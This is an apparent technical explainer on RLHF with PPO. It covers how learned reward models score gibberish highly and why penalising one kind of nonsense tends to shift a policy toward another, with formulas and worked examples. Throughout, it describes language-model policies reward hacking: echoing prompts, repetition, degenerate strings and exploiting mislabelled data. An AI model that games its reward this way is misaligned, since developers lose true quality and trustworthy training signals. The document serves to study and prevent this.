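# Penalising gibberish in PPO training: why suppressing one failure tends to produce another

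## How PPO trains a language model on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers collect comparisons in which people pick the better of several texts, train a second network to predict those choices by scoring texts, and then adjust the language model so that its texts score higher. The second network only approximates what people want, and it gives high scores to some gibberish, such as random characters, word salad or endless repetition. When a language model starts to produce such text during training, developers often add a penalty, which they subtract from the score whenever a check flags the output. The penalty may well stop the nonsense it targets, but other nonsense that the check misses can then take its place.

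Suppose developers want cheerful stories and the scoring network gives high marks to cheerful words. The language model drifts towards "love love love love". The developers subtract a point from any story that repeats a word, and the repetition stops. The stories then become strings like "lovely sunny delighted hug wonderful", which repeat no word but are still meaningless. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training with noisy real-world rewards, describes a similar problem in a real system. Its developers had combined separate penalties for echoing the prompt, low diversity, repetition, fixed patterns and empty replies, and the total could outweigh the ordinary reward of 0.1 to 0.8. The model began copying the prompt, then the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), then any familiar text. The paper attributes this to original writing risking several deductions at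 once, which made copying the safest option even with a penalty on echoes. The developers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent.

### From human comparisons to a reward model

RLHF begins with a pretrained model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It trained the model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Later pipelines usually first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples written by people. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an OpenAI summarisation system, did this with human-written summaries.

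One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, the model that PPO trains. It defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Another copy, the reference model, stays frozen, so it keeps the distribution the model had before reinforcement learning began.

People then compare outputs. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of the same passage and asked them to choose the best. In an earlier version of the task, labellers gave scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons are noisy too. On the cheerfulness task, two labellers chose the same continuation 38 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25 per cent, and even the researchers agreed with one another only 62 per cent of the time.

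To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton recount, people have used since the 1950s to rate players in board games and sports and to predict who will win. Each player has a hidden strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the odds. Put texts in place of players, and write r(x,y) for the strength of output y as a reply to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

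P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent.

The reward model is the network that computes r. Developers typically start it from a copy of the language model, fit a new final layer that puts out a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for each comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen text preferred to rejected text)

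The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen text 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training therefore raises the chosen text's score relative to the other's. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to four texts at once, dividing the exponential of the chosen text's score by the sum of all four exponentials.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which matters when someone later wants to subtract a penalty of a particular size. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scores so that outputs of the original model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each text gets a single score, which Huang and colleagues read at the marker that ends the output, discarding the values that the network computes at earlier tokens.

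Training maximises this score, but it is only a proxy reward, which can at best correlate with the true quality developers care about. As Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, true quality tends to improve at first as training raises the proxy, then get worse while the proxy keeps rising. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), optimisation amplifies the reward model's errors, which occur especially on text unlike its training data, until a high reward no longer indicates a real improvement.

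Reward hacking doesn't have to produce gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarising policy that copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Labellers in a hurry could also check for copying quickly. They preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers themselves found the human summaries better at capturing the overall message. The fault in the proxy was therefore already in the labels before any network had learned from them.

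### The KL-penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on a score alone, replacing the human labels with a classifier that estimated how positive a text sounded. The policy ended up answering different prompts with the same string: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They trained another policy with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its choice of tokens varied, and it produced different nonsense, full of phrases like "Love this ride instantly". Both policies averaged about +8 on the classifier's scale, equivalent to 99.97 per cent confidence that the text was positive. The two runs show that a single reward can give nearly perfect scores to at least two quite different kinds of nonsense. They are not an example of one failure replacing another, because neither included a gibberish penalty.

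The standard restraint is to charge the policy for drifting away from the reference model. Training then maximises

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The policy gives the output probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y|x). The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. If the policy makes a string a thousand times more probable than the reference model does, the logarithm is 6.9. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the reward model's score must be 0.69 higher to offset the penalty. With the 0.03 they used for Reddit posts, it must be only 0.21 higher. If the policy makes an output less probable than the reference model does, the logarithm is negative and the term adds to the reward instead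 of reducing it.

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The KL penalty is named after it. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2 per cent at a time to keep the divergence near a target. The target was 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for descriptiveness (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

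In those tasks the KL penalty helped define the goal, because labellers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug in one run inverted the reward, but training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt, rather than gibberish. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem when training had finished.

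### How PPO updates the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general, changes the policy's weights so that R goes up on average. One round, as Lambert sets it out in *Lecture 3*, goes like this:

1. The current policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each output, and the program subtracts the KL charge.
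3. Another network, the value function, supplies a prediction of the reward, and the program compares the actual reward with it.
4. An optimiser takes a few steps, typically two to four, that make better-than-predicted outputs more probable and worse-than-predicted ones less so.
5. The changed policy generates a new batch, and the round begins again.

Ziegler and colleagues went through 2 million outputs in batches of 1,024 for their style tasks, or nearly 2,000 rounds.

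The comparison in the third step gives the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. If the value function predicted a reward of 0.5 and the output received 2, the advantage is 1.5. Raw reward would be a poor guide because a weak answer to an easy prompt can score as high as a good answer to a hard one. PPO computes an advantage for every token. The KL penalty applies at each token, but the reward model's score is added only at the last one. PPO uses the value function's predictions at each token to spread credit for that score over the earlier tokens.

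The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets how hard the update pushes. A large push is risky, since it rests on a batch of text from a policy that has already begun to change. PPO therefore limits what it can gain from any one batch. For each sampled token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy sampled the batch. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.1 or 0.2.

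If ε is 0.2 and a token starts with a probability of 10 per cent, a positive advantage makes the objective rise until the probability reaches 12 per cent. The objective is flat beyond that, so this batch provides no gradient to raise the probability further. With a negative advantage, the gain stops once the probability falls to 8 per cent. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if the advantage is positive but other updates have lowered the probability to 7 per cent, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient raises the probability again. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through every combination and finds that the gradient is zero only where the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction.

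Clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it can move in total, because ρ resets to 1 with each new batch. A token whose probability starts at 1 per cent and rises by the full 20 per cent with each batch reaches 6 per cent after ten batches and 38 per cent after twenty. Only the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

PPO also learns only from outputs that the policy has sampled. The reward model may give high scores to many strange strings, but a string that the policy never generates is never scored, so it has no direct effect on the weights. Once a few of these high-scoring strings appear in a batch, their advantage is large because the value function predicted an ordinary reward. The update makes them more probable, and the next batch contains more of them. Likewise, a penalty can lower the reward only of nonsense that the policy has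 produced.

Much recent work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how GRPO drops PPO's value function and instead samples a group of outputs for each prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Where a hand-written penalty enters

Developers add their own penalties after the scoring and before the program works out advantages. They need a detector, which may be a simple rule, a statistic, a classifier or another language model acting as judge. In the simplest arrangement the reward becomes

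R(x,y) − c · d(x,y)

where d is 1 if the detector flags the output and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the size of the penalty. From then on the reward model's score, the KL charge and the penalty are a single sum. The update depends on how far that sum fell short of the prediction, and no trace remains of which part was responsible.

Ziegler and colleagues used a rule of this sort in their style tasks. The policy wrote 24 tokens at a time, and labellers find it easier to judge text that resembles a finished sentence, so the researchers showed them only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut off at that stop. To make the policy write such continuations, they gave a fixed reward of −1 during PPO training to any continuation without a full stop in that range. They applied the same rule to summaries, which had to contain a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

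Strictly, this rule replaces the reward model's score, whereas the formula above subtracts from it. On a scale where the original model's outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a reward of −1 is a moderate punishment, but a continuation that the reward model would rate at −2 gets a higher reward without its full stop. The rule also checks for only one punctuation mark. A string of nonsense with a full stop at token 20 passes, so only the reward model or the KL penalty can keep the policy writing sentences. Ziegler and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, which was enough for their purposes. With the KL penalty in force, the continuations they published read mostly as ordinary prose. Five years later, Huang and colleagues used a related rule, under which a summary that doesn't finish with the end marker does not get its reward model score.

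The size of a penalty matters only relative to the other rewards. After the slide into copying, *RLNVR* proposed that all penalties should total no more than half of the typical positive reward. That limit is a rule of thumb from one system, but penalties need to be sized relative to the other rewards for any reward model whose scale is arbitrary.

### Practice since 2019

Most details of the 2019 set-up have since changed. Lambert describes GRPO as the go-to algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. Much training now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. Developers often weaken or remove the KL penalty in this kind of training, reasoning that the model has less to exploit in such a check than in a learned score. Training for stories, counselling and other work without a checkable answer still depends on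 learned judgement, either from a preference reward model or from a language model that marks outputs against a written rubric of criteria.

Developers still use hand-written penalties with algorithms newer than PPO. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes how a reward for length led the model to pad its answers with repeated phrases. Its developers then split each answer into overlapping runs of three words, measured how many were repeats, and gave a negative reward above a threshold. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a system for naming emotions, the metric ignored synonyms, so a longer list of emotion words had a better chance of a match and incurred no penalty. Its developers multiplied the reward by a factor that penalises long lists.

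Some recent failures are easier to overlook than the strings of 2019. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reproduces a story, written by a model trained on rubric scores, in which a clump of symbols interrupts an otherwise fluent sentence. Training on rubric scores also raised the base model's repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6, while the paper's own method, which compares outputs in pairs, lowered it to 7.5. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained on a reward model alone ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, regardless of the prompt. A detector that examines one story at a time is unlikely to flag that word unless someone has already noticed it in the others.

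## Why reward models give nonsense high scores

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data, counting how often it gives the higher score to the text people preferred. This measures its accuracy on one body of text, but in reinforcement learning it scores the policy's own output, which changes with every update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

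A reward model can be much less accurate on the policy's output than on its test set. Suppose it is wrong about every text of one odd kind and right about everything else. If that kind makes up 0.05 per cent of the test set, the reward model is 99.95 per cent accurate there. But if the odd texts get high scores, training makes the policy write more of them. Once they make up 85 per cent of the policy's output, the same reward model is only 15 per cent accurate on that output.

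Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, deliberately built cases where a reward model scores bad outputs highly, and found others in ordinary data. They trace the errors to systematic mistakes in labelling, accidental correlations in the data, and outputs unlike anything the reward model was trained on. They trained their policies with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, and added a KL penalty. They consider the choice of algorithm a separate matter, because any method that raises the reward can end up producing bad outputs if the reward model scores them highly. That seems right, though some algorithms may do so more readily than others.

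### Mislabelled examples

Three of the experiments use Sudoku, where a program can check every answer, so true quality is known exactly. A valid grid has nine rows of nine digits, with no digit repeated in any row, column or 3×3 box. Pang and colleagues wrote each grid out as a string of 81 digits, gave the policy the first 36 to 80 of them, and trained it to write the rest. The reward model was a small classifier that scored each finished grid by its estimated probability of being valid.

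The classifier was trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. To imitate a labelling mistake, the "valid" set included 500 invalid grids, or 0.05 per cent of all the data. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The real-life equivalent would be texts on a rare topic that annotators consistently mislabel.

The classifier was 99.3 per cent accurate on held-out grids. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 complete, invalid grids ending in 7, it classified them all as valid. Its training data couldn't have taught it otherwise, because every grid ending in 7 was labelled "valid". The test set couldn't expose the problem because its labels were wrong in the same way. About 25 of its 50,000 grids were probably mislabelled, and calling those valid counted as correct. Even with corrected labels, 25 errors would have lowered the accuracy by only 0.05 of a percentage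 point.

Soon after reinforcement learning began, about 85 per cent of the policy's outputs ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80 per cent of the grids were valid, but the true figure stayed below 15 per cent throughout. A model that had only learned to imitate the 500,000 positive examples, mistakes included, completed 74.7 per cent of grids correctly. So the labelling mistakes did little visible harm until reinforcement learning optimised against them. The shortcut was probably easier to learn because a final 7 takes one token, while completing a grid properly can take 45 correct ones in a row.

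Public preference datasets seem to contain far more noise than 0.05 per cent. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic tool that flags suspicious labels over five of them:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
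| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent in the Sudoku test. The Sudoku mistakes were all in the same direction and shared a visible feature, so the classifier could learn a rule from them. Random mistakes would mostly lower a reward model's confidence. The two highest figures probably also include many comparisons on which reasonable people disagree. The estimates are high enough that real data could contain many systematic mistakes, but they don't measure how many there are.

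### Accidental correlations

A reward model can also go wrong when every label is right. For a second Sudoku test, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labelled. The last nine digits of a valid grid form its bottom row, so they never repeat. Nine random digits have only about a 0.1 per cent chance (9!/9⁹) of not repeating, and 99.9 per cent of the invalid grids had a repeat in the bottom row. A classifier that checked only that row would therefore be right about 99.95 per cent of the time, close to the 99.9 per cent accuracy of the one they trained.

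The policy's outputs over the first 1,500 training steps were as follows, with the average reward in brackets:

| Last nine digits | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
|---|---|---|
| No repeat | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |
| Repeat | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |

Of the outputs without a repeat, 92.8 per cent were invalid. These invalid outputs earned a reward of 0.983 on average, against 0.999 for valid grids, so getting the other rows right would have raised the reward by only about 0.016.

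The 0.670 is also odd because the classifier rated those grids more likely valid than not, although they fail even the bottom-row test. One possible reason is that the policy's grids all began with at least 36 correct digits, so they looked much more like valid grids than the random ones in the training data did.

Natural data produced the same kind of error in machine translation. Pang and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had marked the errors in English translations of Chinese text. They trained a scorer on these marks to predict whether each token belonged to an error-free stretch, and used its score for each token as the policy's reward. The experts had left 98.3 per cent of ellipses unmarked, which is reasonable because an ellipsis has little content to mistranslate. The scorer therefore gave ellipses a reward close to the maximum wherever they appeared, and by the end of training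 more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained one.

The total reward rose during this run, but the translations did not improve. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human reference translations, the model scored 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never above 21.0 in any run afterwards.

Further runs, each with a newly trained scorer and policy, produced other habits. In one, the policy began to overuse the word "conduct", which accounts for only 0.01 per cent of the tokens in the annotated data and is labelled "no error" in about 95 per cent of its occurrences. Where the human translator had written that 66 countries reported evidence of Zika transmission, the policy wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run, the policy began to overuse "in accordance with".

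Nobody penalised anything between these runs, so they don't show "conduct" taking the place of a banned ellipsis. Pang and colleagues only hypothesise that if developers suppressed particular tokens, the policy might turn to other tokens, or to features that are more obscure and harder to interpret. In slides for a July 2023 talk, they asked whether one could just remove the spurious feature, and illustrated the question with a game of whack-a-mole featuring "conduct", the ellipsis and "in accordance with".

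The runs show that a single annotated dataset can lead to at least three different bad habits, depending on the training run. One habit could replace another only if the same scorer gave both too high a score. That is plausible here, since "conduct" and the ellipsis are both nearly always error-free in the shared data, but the separate runs don't test it.

### Text unlike the training data

In the last Sudoku variant, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1, whether valid or not, so nothing in the data linked other endings to validity. The classifier was 96.5 per cent accurate on held-out grids, which also ended in 1. Pang and colleagues then tested it on invalid grids, and it wrongly accepted one of the 1,000 that ended in 1 and 659 of the 1,000 that ended in a digit from 2 to 9. Reinforcement learning again raised the reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10 per cent of the policy's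 grids were valid.

A reward model returns a number for every string, but training only constrains the numbers for strings that resemble the examples. For other strings, the score can be high or low more or less by accident. The policy keeps the unfamiliar text that scored well, so the errors that survive are the ones that raised the score. If it kept all the unfamiliar text it sampled, the errors might partly cancel out.

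Text can fall outside a reward model's training data simply by being very short. Pang and colleagues trained a policy to summarise clusters of news articles, requiring each summary to be faithful to every article in its cluster. The reward came from a classifier that was trained on people's judgements of faithfulness and was 79 per cent accurate on held-out data. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long. After reinforcement learning, more than 90 per cent of the policy's summaries were two tokens or fewer.

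The classifier's high scores for these summaries aren't exactly wrong. As Pang and colleagues point out, an article can technically entail a nearly empty summary, because the summary contains hardly anything that could be false. The developers had never specified that a summary should be informative, and they didn't need to while every example they collected was. So the incomplete goal contributed as much to this failure as the unreliable score did.

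The last experiment used BLEURT, a metric trained on experts' ratings of translations, as the reward for translating from German to English. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations were more than 40 per cent repetitive, measured as the share of three-token sequences that had already occurred in the text. Even fewer, 0.01 per cent, were longer than 180 tokens.

Reinforcement learning raised the test score on the metric from 63.9 to 65.5. On source texts longer than 180 tokens, however, the policy's translations became steadily more repetitive, and one degenerated into a loop of "and then, you know". Translations of these long texts with more than 40 per cent repetition averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, slightly above the 42.3 average for those with less than 20 per cent.

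That gap of 0.4 is too small to say that BLEURT rewarded repetition, but it did fail to penalise it. The language model itself may have contributed, since models trained only to imitate text often give repetitive strings a high probability. This would also help to explain why the repetition persisted even with a large KL penalty, which only discourages text that has a low probability under the reference model.

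All the policies in these experiments were small, and the Sudoku one had only 43,000 parameters. Pang and colleagues chose its settings to maximise the proxy reward because they wanted to show that such failures exist. That makes the results unsuitable for estimating how common the failures are, which they left to later work.

### Larger and newer reward models

The weakness of those small models also appears in more recent ones. In April 2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reported that the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark, scored gibberish higher than reference answers written by GPT-5.

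*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. The bad answers contain factual errors, ignore an instruction or wander off topic, but language models or people wrote them as ordinary answers. A reward model can therefore do very well on the benchmark (the leader scored 84.1, where guessing would give about 25) without ever being tested on gibberish.

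Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score well on the benchmark work well in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with benchmark score (0.87). The link was weaker in PPO. Across 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers often failed to improve the policy at all. These failures occurred when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on a different set of prompts.

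Their explanation is this mismatch, and it doesn't involve gibberish. Still, we would expect the two uses to differ in this way if the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. When it picks from 16 ordinary answers, it scores only such text, whereas PPO can move the policy towards text that is less similar. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

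Different reward models also have different weak spots. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for bad text that three leading reward models would overrate. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers with no punctuation. People who compared these texts with normal answers judged the overrated text worse in 79 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model. Text overrated by one of the three was seldom overrated by another.

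### Why there should be many kinds of high-scoring nonsense

Part of the explanation is the sheer number of possible responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models built on Llama 3, that meant about 128,000 answers. There would be about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token answers. Preference datasets hold some hundreds of thousands of examples, so almost every possible string is unlike anything in them.

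Most of those strings probably score badly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* found that randomly drawn gibberish scored far below the GPT-5 answers, so reward models don't generally give nonsense high scores. But even if only one three-token string in a billion scored well, there would be two million such strings.

There is also no reason for high-scoring outputs to resemble one another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the reward as a compression of truthfulness, tone, safety and everything else people care about into a single number. Outputs that differ in all these respects can get the same score. Penalising one of them lowers its reward but leaves the rewards of the others unchanged.

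Preference data do little to determine which nonsense a reward model will score highly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so they were interchangeable by the usual test. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries generated by a policy, they disagreed more than half the time, and the disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on.

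The disagreement is limited because all the reward models in a group shared some errors, such as overrating formulaic answers. Christian and colleagues likewise found that similar reward models differed widely but shared a tendency to overvalue common tokens.

But differences between reward models don't prove that any single one has many weak spots, and a policy is usually trained against only one reward model. The closest demonstration comes from older work on image recognition. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to maximise a classifier's confidence. No person could recognise the resulting images, but the network labelled them with more than 99 per cent confidence. Separate searches against the same network produced different images for closely related categories, so the researchers concluded that there are "many different ways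 to fool the same DNN" (deep neural network) for each category.

Success depended on the search method. Evolving individual pixels produced images with 99 per cent confidence for only 45 of 1,000 categories, whereas evolving regular patterns produced high-confidence images for most.

In a small example from text, Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies on one positivity classifier, and the policies earned the same near-perfect score with different nonsense. A typical reward model therefore probably overrates several kinds of nonsense. It is less clear whether ordinary training will find them. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies in the usual way for three times as long as gave the best results, which should have produced plenty of reward hacking. In their simulated set-up, the outputs were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. With the three leading reward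 models, people disagreed with the higher score in only about a fifth of comparisons. Training acts only on text that the policy samples, so a new kind of nonsense replaces the penalised one only if the policy starts to sample it.

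## What a gibberish penalty does to the policy

For any set of rewards, a short formula gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The formula doesn't account for how PPO reaches that policy, including what it happens to sample during training, but it does show where the probability goes when a penalty takes it away from one kind of text.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y. The average KL-penalised reward is

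J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

and the policy that makes J as large as possible is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each output's weight is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the sum of all the weights, so dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in a few lines. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

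r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Put this in place of r(y) in J. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the only policy that maximises J.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, and its derivation implies that r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for all outputs. High-scoring text has become so much more common than in the reference model that the KL penalty cancels its higher reward. No output then has an advantage over any other, so the policy stops changing until someone changes the reward.

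Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They interpret the formula for the best policy with the penalty as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

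Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare any two outputs:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever β is. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward can change those proportions greatly. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, an output whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same reference probability.

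Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every output in some class A multiplies the weight of A by exp(−λ/β) and leaves all other weights unchanged. Because Z also shrinks, the probability removed from A goes to the other outputs in proportion to their weights, which still reflect all of the reward model's other mistakes.

### Three kinds of nonsense

Suppose for simplicity that β is 0.5, all sensible text gets a reward of 1, and the reward model wrongly gives a reward of 6 to every output in three classes of nonsense.

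| Class | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible text | 0.99889 | 1 | 7.4 | 3.9% |
| A | 0.001 | 6 | 162.8 | 86.6% |
| B | 0.0001 | 6 | 16.3 | 8.7% |
| C | 0.00001 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.9% |

The reference model writes nonsense about once in 900 outputs, while the best policy for this reward writes it 96 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that nonsense is A. Developers who read a few dozen samples would see A everywhere and might not notice that B was a separate problem.

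They subtract 5 from the reward of A, which brings it down to that of sensible text. A's weight falls by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Later they penalise B in the same way, and then C:

| Penalised | Sensible text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% | 86.6% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| A | 29.2% | 0.03% | 64.4% | 6.4% |
| A and B | 81.9% | 0.08% | 0.01% | 18.1% |
| A, B and C | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

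The penalty makes A less common and reduces total nonsense from 96 to 71 per cent. But the probability of everything else grows by a factor of 7.4, and because B was more than twice as common as sensible text to begin with, most of the probability taken from A goes to B.

A harsher penalty on A would make almost no difference. Even an infinite penalty, which amounts to a ban, leaves B at 64.4 per cent. Korbak and colleagues discuss bans using the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. A ban removes the strings that contain swear words and leaves all others in their original proportions, so the rest of the system's language doesn't degenerate. That works well when the proportions come from an ordinary language model, but here the reward has already tilted them towards B, and a ban on A preserves that tilt.

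### When nonsense outweighs sensible text

Write q_S and r_S for the reference probability and reward of sensible text, and qᵢ and rᵢ for those of each unpenalised class of nonsense. If the penalties are large enough for the penalised classes to be negligible, nonsense makes up more than half of the best policy's output when

Σ qᵢ · exp((rᵢ − r_S) / β) > q_S

In the example the exponential is about 22,000, so the policy produces more nonsense than sensible text if the reference model produces the unpenalised kinds of nonsense more than about once in 22,000 outputs. B, at one in 10,000, is above that threshold, but C, at one in 100,000, is below it, which is why the policy produced mostly sensible text after the second penalty.

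The outcome can be much worse when the nonsense is spread over many small classes. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵ and a reward of 6. Together they make up 95.7 per cent of the best policy's output, and penalising one of them lowers that to 95.6 per cent. Developers would have to penalise 96 of the 100 before sensible text became the majority, and they would see hardly any improvement for most of that time, even if every penalty worked exactly as intended. This case is the main concern if reward models overrate many unrelated kinds of nonsense.

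The factor of 22,000 depends only on the reward gap divided by β, so at a lower β a much smaller error than 6 against 1 can produce it. At the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a lead of 1 is enough, which is one standard deviation on their normalised scale. At their β of 0.03 for Reddit posts, a lead of 0.3 is enough.

A larger β makes the condition harder to meet. With β at 1, the multiplier in the example is only 148, and the three classes make up 14 per cent of the output without any gibberish penalty. With β just below 0.43, the policy produces C more often than sensible text once the developers have penalised A and B. Evidence on how well KL penalties restrain real policies comes later.

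GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. The reference model favoured the region with a reward of 0.75 over the one with a reward of 1.0. According to the formula, the optimum would switch to the higher-reward region once β fell below about 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Their simulated policy was simple enough to reach its optimum, but a language model trained with PPO may not reach its own.

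### What a negative advantage does to probabilities

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective behind the formula. They update the policy in small steps, using the advantages of the outputs it has just generated.

If the policy in the example has reached its optimum, the reward minus the KL penalty is 2.6 for every class. The gibberish penalty lowers this to −2.4 for A, and since A is 87 per cent of the output, the average drops to −1.7. Once the value function has learned to predict that average, A has an advantage of −0.7, while B, C and sensible text all have an advantage of +4.3, so the advantages don't favour sensible text over the remaining nonsense.

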